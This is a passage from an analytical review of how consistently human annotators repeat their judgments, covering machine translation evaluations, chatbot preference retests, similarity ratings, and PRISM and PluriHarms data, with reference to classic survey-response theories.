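Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether crowdworkers had rushed or whether researchers judged differently because they knew the systems. Comparing the two kappas narrows this down a little. If every crowdworker made random errors at the same rate, both kappas would shrink by roughly the same factor. Self-agreement fell from 0.56 for researchers to 0.47 for crowdworkers, so agreement with others should have fallen from 0.40 to about 0.33, but it fell to 0.26. Uniform carelessness therefore accounts for about half of the drop in agreement with others. The rest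 could come from crowdworkers applying different standards, or from some of them being much more careless than others. English to Czech looks like a case of extreme carelessness or poor knowledge of the language, since crowdworkers had a kappa of only 0.08 with each other and 0.24 with themselves. For Russian to English, crowdworkers were more consistent with themselves than the researchers were.

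### Why a changed ranking is not a flip

Self-agreement of 67% doesn't mean that judges reversed their preferences 33% of the time, because they could also change to or from a tie. The organizers did not count these changes separately from full reversals.

The chance level does allow a rough bound. Let t be the share of comparisons that end in a tie, and suppose the two translations in a pair are otherwise equally likely to win. Chance agreement is then

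t² + (1 − t)²/2.

Setting this equal to the 39.6% for 2012 gives a tie rate, t, of about 13%. The equation's other solution, 54%, is ruled out by the counts of untied comparisons. If ties were equally common among repeated pairs, at most 26% of those pairs had a tie on exactly one of the two occasions. Judges changed 32.9% of their answers, so full reversals made up between 7% and 33% of repeated pairs. That range is too wide to tell whether translation judges were steadier than chatbot annotators.

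Chance agreement is also lower with three answers than with two. The organizers first set it at one third, which assumes that judges pick each answer equally often. In 2011 they switched to the observed frequency of each answer, noting that even assigning the five ranks at random would produce a tie only a fifth of the time. Recalculating the 2010 kappa between judges this way lowered it from 0.44 to 0.41.

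Converting the workshop's kappas to percent agreement allows a loose comparison with two-way labels. On a question with two equally common answers, the self-agreement kappas in the table would correspond to retest agreement of 73 to 79%, and the kappas between judges to agreement of 64 to 70%. The second range is within the 60 to 75% found in preference datasets. But the conversion probably overstates how well the translation judges would agree on two-way labels, because they could call a tie where annotators without that option would have to guess.

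The short gap between repeats probably raises self-agreement too. In 2011 judges spent 361 hours on about 13,000 rankings, or roughly 100 seconds each. At that pace, a screen repeated within a batch of 20 could appear within minutes of the original, and the judge might recognize the same five translations.

### What the organizers changed

In the 2007 evaluation, judges scored each translation separately for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content it kept. Two judges gave the same sentence the same score less than 40% of the time, with kappas of 0.225 to 0.25. Because agreement was low and scoring was slow, the organizers made their first major change: they dropped the scores and introduced the yes-or-no question about phrases.

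In 2008 the competition's organizers wondered whether ranking whole sentences was "simply too complex, involving too many aspects", but they kept the task. Judgments of phrases were faster and more repeatable. However, their correlation with the sentence rankings was only about 0.5, so they were a poor measure of what the competition was meant to assess.

Later changes mostly concerned who did the judging. In 2010 the organizers discarded the work of three judges who agreed with others less than a third of the time and had no apparent link to a competing team. They kept the work of four judges who agreed with others just as rarely but did have such a link. In 2012 they brought in crowdworkers and screened them with comparisons on which earlier judges had largely agreed. Callison-Burch and colleagues found somewhat lower agreement in 2012 than in 2011, but their 2011 figures included the easy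 comparisons with human translations. Without those, agreement between judges was almost the same in both years, and self-agreement fell by only 1.4 points.

The 2013 organizers rejected crowdworkers who completed at least ten control comparisons and failed more than half of them. In a test on Russian to English, raising the pass mark from 50% to 60% increased the kappa between crowdworkers from 0.23 to 0.34 but removed 40% of the rankings. The following year the organizers used only researchers and trusted volunteers, because crowdworkers had agreed poorly with each other in some languages. They collected about a third as many pairwise rankings and relied on a better statistical method to get clear results from them.

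All these screening rules tested whether judges agreed with other people, and none used a judge's repeat judgments, though the organizers had them. Rules like these can remove a careful judge with unusual but stable standards along with someone clicking at random, even though the two would differ in self-agreement.

This may not have mattered much for a competition. One of the models that Bojar and colleagues tested in 2014 gives each system an average ability and adds random noise to every judgment to represent both the subjectivity of the task and the differences among annotators. A single noise term is enough to find which system people prefer on average, but it can't show whether a judge who disagreed with the others would do so again.

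The organizers usually described self-agreement as moderate, using a conventional scale for kappa. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) considered it low and argued that the field was therefore measuring progress against inconsistent human judgments.

### Self-agreement outside translation

Few other areas of language processing have comparable figures. Abercrombie and colleagues followed a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and their search in September 2022 returned 138 publications, of which 56 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't qualify. Those 56 make up less than 0.07% of the field's main archive. That percentage understates how often researchers report self-agreement, since many papers in the archive involve no human labeling, and a keyword search will miss authors who used other terms. Still, 13 of the 56 were annual reports from the translation workshop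 and the conference that grew out of it.

The reason given for repeating items, if any, was usually quality control. None of the papers suggested that inconsistency might be informative in itself. Two of them tested the effect of waiting. In one, consistency in matching words between languages declined steadily over intervals of one week, two weeks and a month. In the other, sentiment ratings became more inconsistent as the interval grew from minutes to days. Both results suggest that the translation judges would have repeated fewer of their answers after a longer break.

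Across all four tasks in their own two-week experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues found average self-agreement of 74.2% and agreement between annotators of 66.7%. Self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5% among the 16 annotators, so a few careless people can't explain the average. The gap was largest for textual entailment, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Self-agreement on that task was 72.6%, and agreement between annotators was 58.6%. The gap was only 6 points for judging whether a text was offensive, a supposedly subjective task. If the gap measures lasting differences between people, those differences were greatest on a task that researchers usually treat as objective.

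Chance-corrected scores were much lower, averaging 0.23 within annotators and 0.04 between them, though the team had deliberately picked disputed items.

The authors argue that stability, whether a person repeats a label, and reliability, whether different people choose the same one, are separate properties and that researchers should report both. They had hoped that two combinations of these properties would identify subjective and ambiguous items, and they also describe the other two combinations. High stability and high reliability suggest a straightforward item. High reliability with low stability should be rare, but could result from systematic errors or from a whole population changing its views between the two rounds.

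The variance identity implies that annotators who agree with each other should also be stable, though stable annotators can still disagree with each other. The experiment fits this pattern. About 77% of items were either high on both measures or low on both, 14.5% were stable but disputed, and 9% had high agreement between annotators but low stability. Some of that 9% is probably sampling error, because each item's stability is estimated from 16 repeated labels, with a standard error of around 11 points.

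## Chatbot response pairs judged again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes what appears to be the only published retest in which people chose between the same two chatbot responses on different days. The retest was a small part of a study of whether people prefer answers that draw on personal details the assistant remembers about its user. The researchers repeated 75 judgments to check how consistent the choices were.

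### Ten people and their own questions

Participants used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to generate a personal profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved nine entries from these memories and had a language model answer twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw the two answers side by side, labeled A and B, and compared them on a five-point scale. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same".

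One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer without memories suggested two work sessions and a final run-through. The answer with memories scheduled the first session for noon, because the profile listed that as the participant's most productive time. The participant rated the answer without memories "much better" and gave no reason.

Three days after the first session, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming all judgments are independent.

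| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The overall rate, about 32%, is what we would expect if participants had a 0.8 probability of choosing one particular response each time they judged a pair and never called a tie. The interval is wide, though, and participants may have changed their answers between 23% and 43% of the time.

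Even that range is probably too narrow, because the 75 judgments came from only ten people, and one careless or forgetful participant could account for several of the changes. If the correlation between the same person's repeat judgments were 0.1, the 75 judgments would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 53–80%. The paper doesn't break the results down by person, so the real correlation is unknown.

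The difference between strong and slight preferences is even less certain. It is 15 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 37, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Detecting a true difference of 15 points with 80% probability would take around 290 pairs, and more after accounting for clustering. The direction is still believable, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will be more consistent when one response is clearly better, and strength ratings should at least partly reflect how clear the difference is.

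Strong preferences also made up 61% of the repeated pairs but only 43% of the main dataset (291 of the 673 preferences that the researchers kept after quality checks). Reweighting the retest to match the main dataset lowers agreement to about 65%.

### How many changes were reversals

All 75 first judgments favored one of the responses. Since 18% of the judgments in the main dataset were ties, the researchers almost certainly excluded ties from the retest or its analysis. They counted a repeat judgment as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response both times, so a change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" lowered the consistency rate as much as a full reversal. They didn't report how many of the 24 changed judgments were changes to a tie, so 32% is an upper bound on the flip rate in this sample.

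Two studies of disagreement between people suggest that it matters whether a mismatch involves a tie or opposite choices. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while another picked a winner. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare AI-generated research ideas. Two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10% of the time, so more than four-fifths of their mismatches must have involved a tie.

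If participants in the retest called a tie on 18% of the repeated pairs, the same rate as in the main dataset, ties would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changes. That would leave 10 or 11 full reversals, about 14% of the repeated pairs. Among the pairs that participants decided both times, they would have picked the same response about 83% of the time. The published counts don't show whether annotators switched sides on about one pair in seven, as in this example, or on one in three, which would make them much less consistent.

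Ties also affect the comparison with the translation judges, whose kappas for self-agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. If nobody in the chatbot retest chose a tie the second time, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.36. If 18% of the second judgments were ties, chance agreement drops to 41% and kappa rises to 0.46. Either way, the chatbot users look no more consistent than the translation judges, but they waited three days between judgments, while many of the translation judges may have waited only minutes.

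Participants with fixed preferences would have had to choose wrongly in about 15% of judgments for mistakes alone to change 26% of their strong preference labels. That error rate seems high for people who had just called one answer to their own question much better than the other, although ties could again account for some of the changes.

### Why the study has no matching agreement between people

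Each participant judged answers to their own queries, written with their own memories. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so the 68% cannot be compared with agreement between annotators. The 72% agreement between labelers in the early summarization work cannot replace that comparison, because it comes from a different task and falls within the interval around 68%.

The choice of pairs may have affected consistency in either direction. A language model ranked each participant's 100 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 in which using memory changed the answer most. This removed pairs of nearly identical answers, on which people would choose almost at random. But answers that differ a lot in content can still be about equally appealing. With the ordinary instructions for using memory, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the answer without them 41.9%.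 A person who finds personal details useful but slightly intrusive could choose differently on different days.

Using participants' own queries also has mixed effects. Participants knew what they had wanted from the answer, which should make their choices steadier. They may also have remembered an answer that mentioned their own dinner or weekend and repeated their first choice. But their circumstances could have changed. One participant had asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings that week, and may have seen the question differently after watching them.

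People can also change their minds after using an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks, collected 182 of their chatbot conversations and asked them to rate responses again later. Some revised their ratings after running a chatbot's code or cooking a recipe it had suggested. Participants rated single responses, so the study doesn't give a flip rate, but it shows that a changed judgment can reflect better information. Such changes were probably less common in the three-day retest, because the researchers had generated the answers for the experiment and participants had little reason to try them out.

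The paper doesn't state whether the two answers kept their positions on the screen. A habit of favoring the left or right answer would have made participants look more consistent if the positions stayed the same, but would have added reversals if they sometimes swapped. The kidney-allocation study in *Moral Change or Noise?* avoided this ambiguity by randomizing the order each time a question appeared.

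### Training on strong preferences only

Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on pairs rated "much better". This left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed quality checks, excluding 382 slight preferences and 148 ties.

The strong labels that were kept are probably more repeatable than the slight ones that were dropped, though participants changed about a quarter of their strong judgments in the retest. The slight labels were noisy but may still have been useful. If random noise reverses each label independently, the information a label carries about a close preference is multiplied by 2R − 1, where R is retest agreement. This factor is 0.48 for strong preferences and 0.17 for slight ones. The 291 strong labels are therefore roughly equivalent to 139 noiseless labels, and the 382 slight ones would have added about 66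 more. The estimate for slight labels rests on 29 repeated pairs, so their true contribution could be close to zero or much larger.

Dropping slight preferences and ties also leaves the model with training examples in which participants felt strongly about an answer, and few or none in which using memories made little difference to them. The model may then predict strong reactions well but exaggerate the difference between two answers that most users would find equally good. Giving slight preferences less weight would have kept some information about these weaker reactions while limiting the effect of noise in those labels.

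The finished model combines 12 features, such as the number of headings and the relevance of the memories. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of participants it had not seen, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. Retest agreement, like agreement between annotators, isn't an upper limit on accuracy. A model that always predicted each participant's more common choice would match between 74% and 85% of the labels, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across pairs. The interval around the 73.9% widens that range.

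The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. If participants had the same choice probability on every strongly rated pair, a model could exceed about 85% on a subset only by luck. Luck is possible with only about 73 pairs, but the result also fits a mixture in which some "much better" ratings reflect clear preferences and others are close to coin tosses. If so, one strength rating is a fairly weak guide to whether a person would repeat the choice.

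### Similarity ratings changed less

People were more consistent when they judged how similar two responses were. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of response pairs from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). They rated overall similarity in the first round, and the next day they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form (layout, structure and wording). In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the responses in reversed order and at least 12 other items in between.

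This produced 24 repeated ratings for each question. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that corrects for chance, as kappa does, and also works for ordered scales.

| Question | Exact repeats | Repeats within one point | Different annotators within one point | Alpha between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
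| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

Even if all 24 repeat ratings fall within one point of the originals, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as 12%. But if annotators had differed from themselves as much as from each other, the chance of all 24 falling within one point would have been less than 2% on each of the three questions. Annotators seem to have held different standards of similarity and applied them consistently, at least over a short period. They were also paying attention, giving the top rating in 46 of the 48 cases where the two responses were identical.

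The similarity ratings look more stable than the preferences partly because the two studies counted changes differently. A move from "somewhat similar" to "clearly similar" looks stable because it is within one point, while a one-point move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat the preference. Only 67% to 79% of the similarity ratings were exact repeats, compared with 100% within one point, but repeating an exact rating on a five-point scale is harder than picking the same side twice.

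When an annotator finds two responses almost equally good, a tiny shift in opinion is also enough to reverse the preference label, while the same shift would change a similarity rating by one point at most. Swapping the order of the responses can expose a habit of favoring whichever comes first or second, but it doesn't matter for similarity because A is as similar to B as B is to A.

A preference depends on both the text and what the annotator wants from the answer. Qiu and colleagues defined each point on the scale, gave three worked examples and told annotators to ignore which response was better. In the memory study, participants decided for themselves how much a personal touch mattered compared with brevity or completeness, and they could weigh these qualities differently three days later.

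The time between ratings may explain as much as any of these factors. Both rounds of similarity ratings took about an hour, so a repeat could come around nine minutes after the original, and some annotators may have remembered their first rating. A fair test would have the same people judge both similarity and preference on the same pairs, with the same delay.

### Other studies with repeated judgments

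Very few other studies from 2025 and 2026 had people judge the same response pairs again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) wrote in *Rating Roulette* that data on self-consistency was "completely missing" from the human annotations in existing benchmarks. They measured it in language model judges instead. The most consistent of their three models gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of conversation pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for such judges, with rates above 20% on 28% of questions. These figures reflect randomness in how a model generates text, so they can't substitute for human retests.

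*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes close to a human retest. The researchers collected human judgments of pairs in both orders to see whether the verdicts matched, but used different annotators for each order so that memory couldn't influence the result. Any mismatch could therefore come from the order, differences between annotators, or an annotator's own inconsistency. The researchers estimated that repeating their full set of checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

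Some datasets have many choices per person but no repeats. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts each, including some written by AI. Agreement between annotators was very low, with an average kappa of 0.14. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Predictable choices would be evidence of stable personal taste, but this figure is inflated because the researchers tested the model at ten stages of training and kept the stage that scored best on those same ten choices. If someone guessed the results of ten coin tosses ten separate times, their best score would average 74%. The stages of training aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller than in this example, but the 75.8% still can't show how often these readers would have repeated their choices.

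Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose that companies show annotators some pairs twice to check the quality of their work. In their model an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. A careful annotator's two labels differ with probability δ/2, so that

retest agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

They expect δ to be small, but they have no human retest data to estimate it from. Retest agreement of 68% makes η(1 − δ) equal to 0.36. If δ were zero, participants in the memory study would have been guessing on 64% of their pairs. Leaving out ties could raise agreement to about 83%, but that would still imply guessing on a third of the pairs. It seems more likely that people who judged carefully also changed some of their answers. A company that tied pay to self-consistency would then penalize annotators for being given close pairs, unless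 it adjusted for difficulty.

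## Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, and whether unstable answers are preferences at all

In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or guesses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many annotations are not preferences at all, even when the annotator is paying attention. Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which the same person scored identical or very similar items.

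### Four kinds of answer

They sort annotations into four categories. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion, given perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that the annotator forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind at the time. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a response the annotator didn't read. A *genuine preference* may still be "uncrystallized", meaning that the annotator cares about the issue but has not settled on a view.

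RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining many labels recovers the true preferences. Researchers who study disagreement between annotators have mostly questioned the last assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues say the other two come first, because no method of combining answers can recover a preference that nobody holds. If a developer mistakes non-attitudes for a clash of values, for example, a personalized model may learn noise.

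They propose using consistency to tell the categories apart. Answers that change when the identical question is repeated would indicate a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording would indicate a constructed preference. They acknowledge that checking consistency can't detect a stable misreading of the instructions, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

### What the PRISM pairs compare

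In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

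Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs contained the same response twice. In the other 71, participants had rated two different texts and may have liked one better. In 44 of the 65 pairs with identical responses, both also came from the same model, although participants didn't know which model had written a response.

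In these 44 pairs, the same person gave identical text scores that differed by 35 points on average. The pairs can't tell us how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and didn't report how many identical responses received similar scores.

Ordinary noise also produces shifts that pass the 15-point cutoff. The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within annotators, and they take a shift of that size as a sign of more than rating noise. But if shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction.

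### Why the median annotator appears inconsistent 56% of the time

The same paper gives a median inconsistency rate of 56.4% per annotator in PRISM. But only 103 annotators, or 26.6% of those with at least one of the 683 pairs, had any inconsistency, so the median in that set is zero. The 56.4% therefore can't be explained by some people contributing many more pairs than others, which can make a median differ from a pooled rate.

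The 56.4% figure fits a different set of 43,933 pairs, which the researchers used to test their similarity cutoff. In that set, 54.9% of pairs differed by at least 15 points, and nearly every annotator had at least one such pair.

The larger set probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM contains 27,172 human messages, of which 26,673 are distinct, so participants can't have retyped prompts often enough to produce tens of thousands of pairs. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs, and based on the published counts, the opening turns alone would produce between 42,000 and 44,000 pairs. If the pairs came from there, a 15-point difference usually means that someone preferred one model's answer to another's, which is what the ratings were meant to record.

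### How the researchers classified 44 cases

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but uncrystallized preference. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

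The researchers did the classification themselves and report no measure of agreement between coders. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They call the last judgment the key one. They also say the final step was interpretive and other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

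The researchers coded all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They coded none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases that way. This pattern follows largely from the coding rules, under which nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, although the researchers see it as support for their categories. The pattern also can't show that greetings produce more unstable ratings than political questions, because the researchers coded only unstable cases.

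The scores did little to separate the categories. Scores of 100 and 50 counted as a non-attitude for a reply to a thank-you message, but as a constructed preference when a user asked for a story and got cookbook advice. Scores of 91 and 50 counted as an artifact when the model only repeated the user's words. Under the researchers' own consistency rule, all 44 cases would point to non-attitudes, because each involves different scores for identical content.

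In some of the cases, the annotator may have rated two identical replies side by side rather than the same reply on two occasions, since PRISM showed two samples from one model after the opening turn. The reply to the thank-you message may be an example. It mentioned tips on investing money, and a model is unlikely to repeat such a specific reply word for word in a separate conversation.

The slider also recorded a score of 50 if nobody moved it, and Kirk and colleagues found a spike at that score. Four of the nine PRISM examples the paper describes include a 50. Someone who saw two identical replies might have rated one and left the other's slider untouched. This can't fully explain the greeting case, because three copies from one model can't all have appeared in the same turn. The dataset records each response's turn, so researchers can check how many of the 44 cases were side-by-side copies.

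### From changed ratings to reversed choices

Even a large change in a rating doesn't always reverse a preference. If an annotator's score for one answer falls from 87 to 54, the preference reverses only if the competing answer's score lies between those numbers. A person who is harsher on the second day may lower both scores and keep the same order.

Suppose that 20% of repeated ratings differ by 15 points or more and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The difference between two ratings of the same answer would then have a standard deviation of 11.7 points. For two answers whose usual scores differ by g points, the chance of ranking them in the usual order is

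p = Φ(g/11.7),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Putting p into the formula 2p(1 − p) gives a flip rate of 45% for a gap of 5 points, 18% for 15 points and 1% for 30 points. The same unsteadiness in ratings can therefore make preferences look close to random or almost perfectly stable, depending on how far apart the answers are.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four models at once. At the end of each session, participants rated and ranked the four conversations. The conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

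Kendall's tau between the full orderings averaged 0.57. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, participants' ratings and rankings disagreed on 21 or 22% of model pairs, even though participants gave both within a few minutes of each other. Ties in the ratings would mean fewer true contradictions.

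This isn't a flip rate either, because the question changed from a rating to a ranking. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that changing the question can reverse a preference. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. The PRISM-X participants may have weighed the conversations differently when ranking them, or they may have placed the sliders imprecisely.

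Their general principles seemed much steadier. When shown the description of good AI behavior they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, 46.8% edited it when given the chance, and people may readily endorse a statement they know is their own. Asking them to write a new description before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

### Harm ratings for similar requests

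*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings across seven pairs of similar prompts instead. A person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons.

For four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, such as a more graphic request about animal cruelty compared with a milder one. In about 106 of the 240 cases, annotators rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected, so these cases should not count as inconsistencies. The researchers' stricter analysis left 78 inconsistent comparisons (11.6%). In 31 of these, annotators rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

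The other 47 came from the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, and there the scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Annotators differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

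The reactor prompts show the clearest sign of a wording effect, because the average fell by 15 points. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. For the software prompts, the averages were almost the same, so the large individual changes must have gone in both directions. The wording could have affected people in opposite ways, or the changes could be ordinary variation between ratings.

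Separating the two would require the same people to rate identical prompts twice as well as reworded ones. If 20% changed by more than 30 points on an identical prompt, a figure of 22% after rewording would be almost no evidence of a wording effect. A small follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, with 15 participants and two reworded pairs, found a statistically significant shift for one pair but doesn't provide an identical-prompt baseline.

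### Whether stricter annotators are really more consistent

The paper also reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm classifications. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency, based on how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that person's ratings.

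A low ratio counts as a sign of stable preferences, but the prompts within a theme were meant to vary. Li and colleagues generated 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, before selecting the final 150 prompts. Their firearms example runs from a question about buying a gun legally to a request for help with smuggling. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between such prompts will get a higher ratio than one who reacts only to the topic.

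Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent people tend to be more permissive. Part of this pattern could arise because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

The ratio falls when a strict annotator reaches the top of the scale mainly on harmful themes. Uniformly high ratings would not lower it on their own, because the variance within themes and the variance of random sets would both shrink. Suppose a permissive annotator rates five prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the last three belong to one theme. The variance within the theme divided by the variance of all five is 0.33. A stricter annotator would rate every prompt 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so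 the ratings are 40, 60, 80, 100 and 100. The ratio falls to 0.16, although the two annotators differ only in overall strictness.

Clearly harmful test prompts in PluriHarms averaged 92, close to the ceiling of 100. Recalculating the correlation using only prompts that strict annotators rated well below 100 would show how much of it depends on the ceiling effect.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce from the more detailed results. The researchers drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only annotators with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only those with high ratios changed it on 11. The headline figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, only 17 of those changes came from removing the supposedly inconsistent annotators.

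Some verdicts will inevitably change when one group rates everything 13 points higher and the cutoff stays at 50. The paper has no comparison with panels drawn from a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### Inattention and better models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the annotators were not just careless, since carelessness should have affected the obvious cases as well as the reworded pairs. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people for failing attention checks, and the remaining annotators separated clearly harmful prompts from harmless ones.

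Attention checks catch habitual carelessness better than occasional slips. An annotator who slips on 5% of items will pass all three checks at least 86% of the time, but make seven or eight mistakes over 150 prompts. An average of 92 for harmful prompts can also include a few very low scores.

Still, the equivalent pairs suggest that random slips explain only a small part of the variation. If annotators gave a random score 5% of the time, about 6% of them would give scores more than 30 points apart on the Goldman Sachs pair, close to the observed 5%. On the software and reactor pairs, the same slip rate would produce gaps that large for only about 4% of annotators, but the actual figures were 22% and 24%. People were probably less certain how harmful the technical requests were, or more likely to misread them. The researchers are right that uniform inattention can't explain the variation,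 but being unsure about a difficult question doesn't show that someone has no view.

Their similar argument about PRISM is weaker because their coding rules created most of the pattern it relies on. Generic content produced non-attitudes and value-laden content produced constructed preferences, and they say inattention can't explain that difference.

Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise and could model it in more detail. The researchers are sympathetic, but point out that random errors cancel out over many labels, while a tendency to react to wording or layout may not. They suggest that future models could represent these effects explicitly. This would require data in which wording or layout varied while the content stayed the same.

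They also looked for traits that might identify inconsistent annotators in advance, but age, education, politics and psychological measures barely predicted the inconsistency ratio in PluriHarms. The ratio varied more between harm themes than between people, which fits their view that instability depends on the question. It also fits the simpler explanation that some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

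### The older dispute over unstable survey answers

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. His *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. On whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a population made up of one group with firm opinions and another that answered as if by tossing a coin.

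Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated each answer as a stable attitude plus measurement error and estimated that the underlying attitudes hardly changed. He attributed the instability mainly to vague questions, which even well-informed people answered unreliably.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have several, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone might support welfare spending after thinking about a struggling neighbor and oppose it after thinking about taxes. Each answer represents only part of what the person thinks, though neither is an error.

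We can state all three accounts in terms of p, here a person's chance of picking side A. For Converse, p is 0 or 1 for people with opinions and 0.5 for everyone else. For Achen, everyone leans clearly one way but sometimes answers wrongly, so p might be 0.8 or 0.2. For Zaller and Feldman, p depends on the person's mix of considerations and can take any value.

### What a third interview can show

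Suppose 65% of people give the same answer in the first two interviews, as Converse found. Under Converse's account, 30% would have firm opinions and 70% would answer at random. Under a simple version of Achen's account, everyone would give their preferred answer 77% of the time.

These accounts predict the same rates of repeated answers in a third interview. Of those who changed their answer between the first two, half should keep the new answer and half should return to the old one. Of those who gave the same answer twice, 73% should give it again. The sampling account also predicts these numbers if the mix of salient considerations stays the same. When there are two possible answers and each person's probability p of giving one of them is fixed, all these rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p), which the first two interviews already determine.

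If 35% of people truly switched sides from one interview to the next, 65% of those who had switched would keep their new answer the next time, and agreement between the first and third interviews would fall to about 55%. Converse found that answers four years apart were about as similar as answers two years apart. This is evidence against steady change, but it doesn't show whether the instability came from random answers or measurement error.

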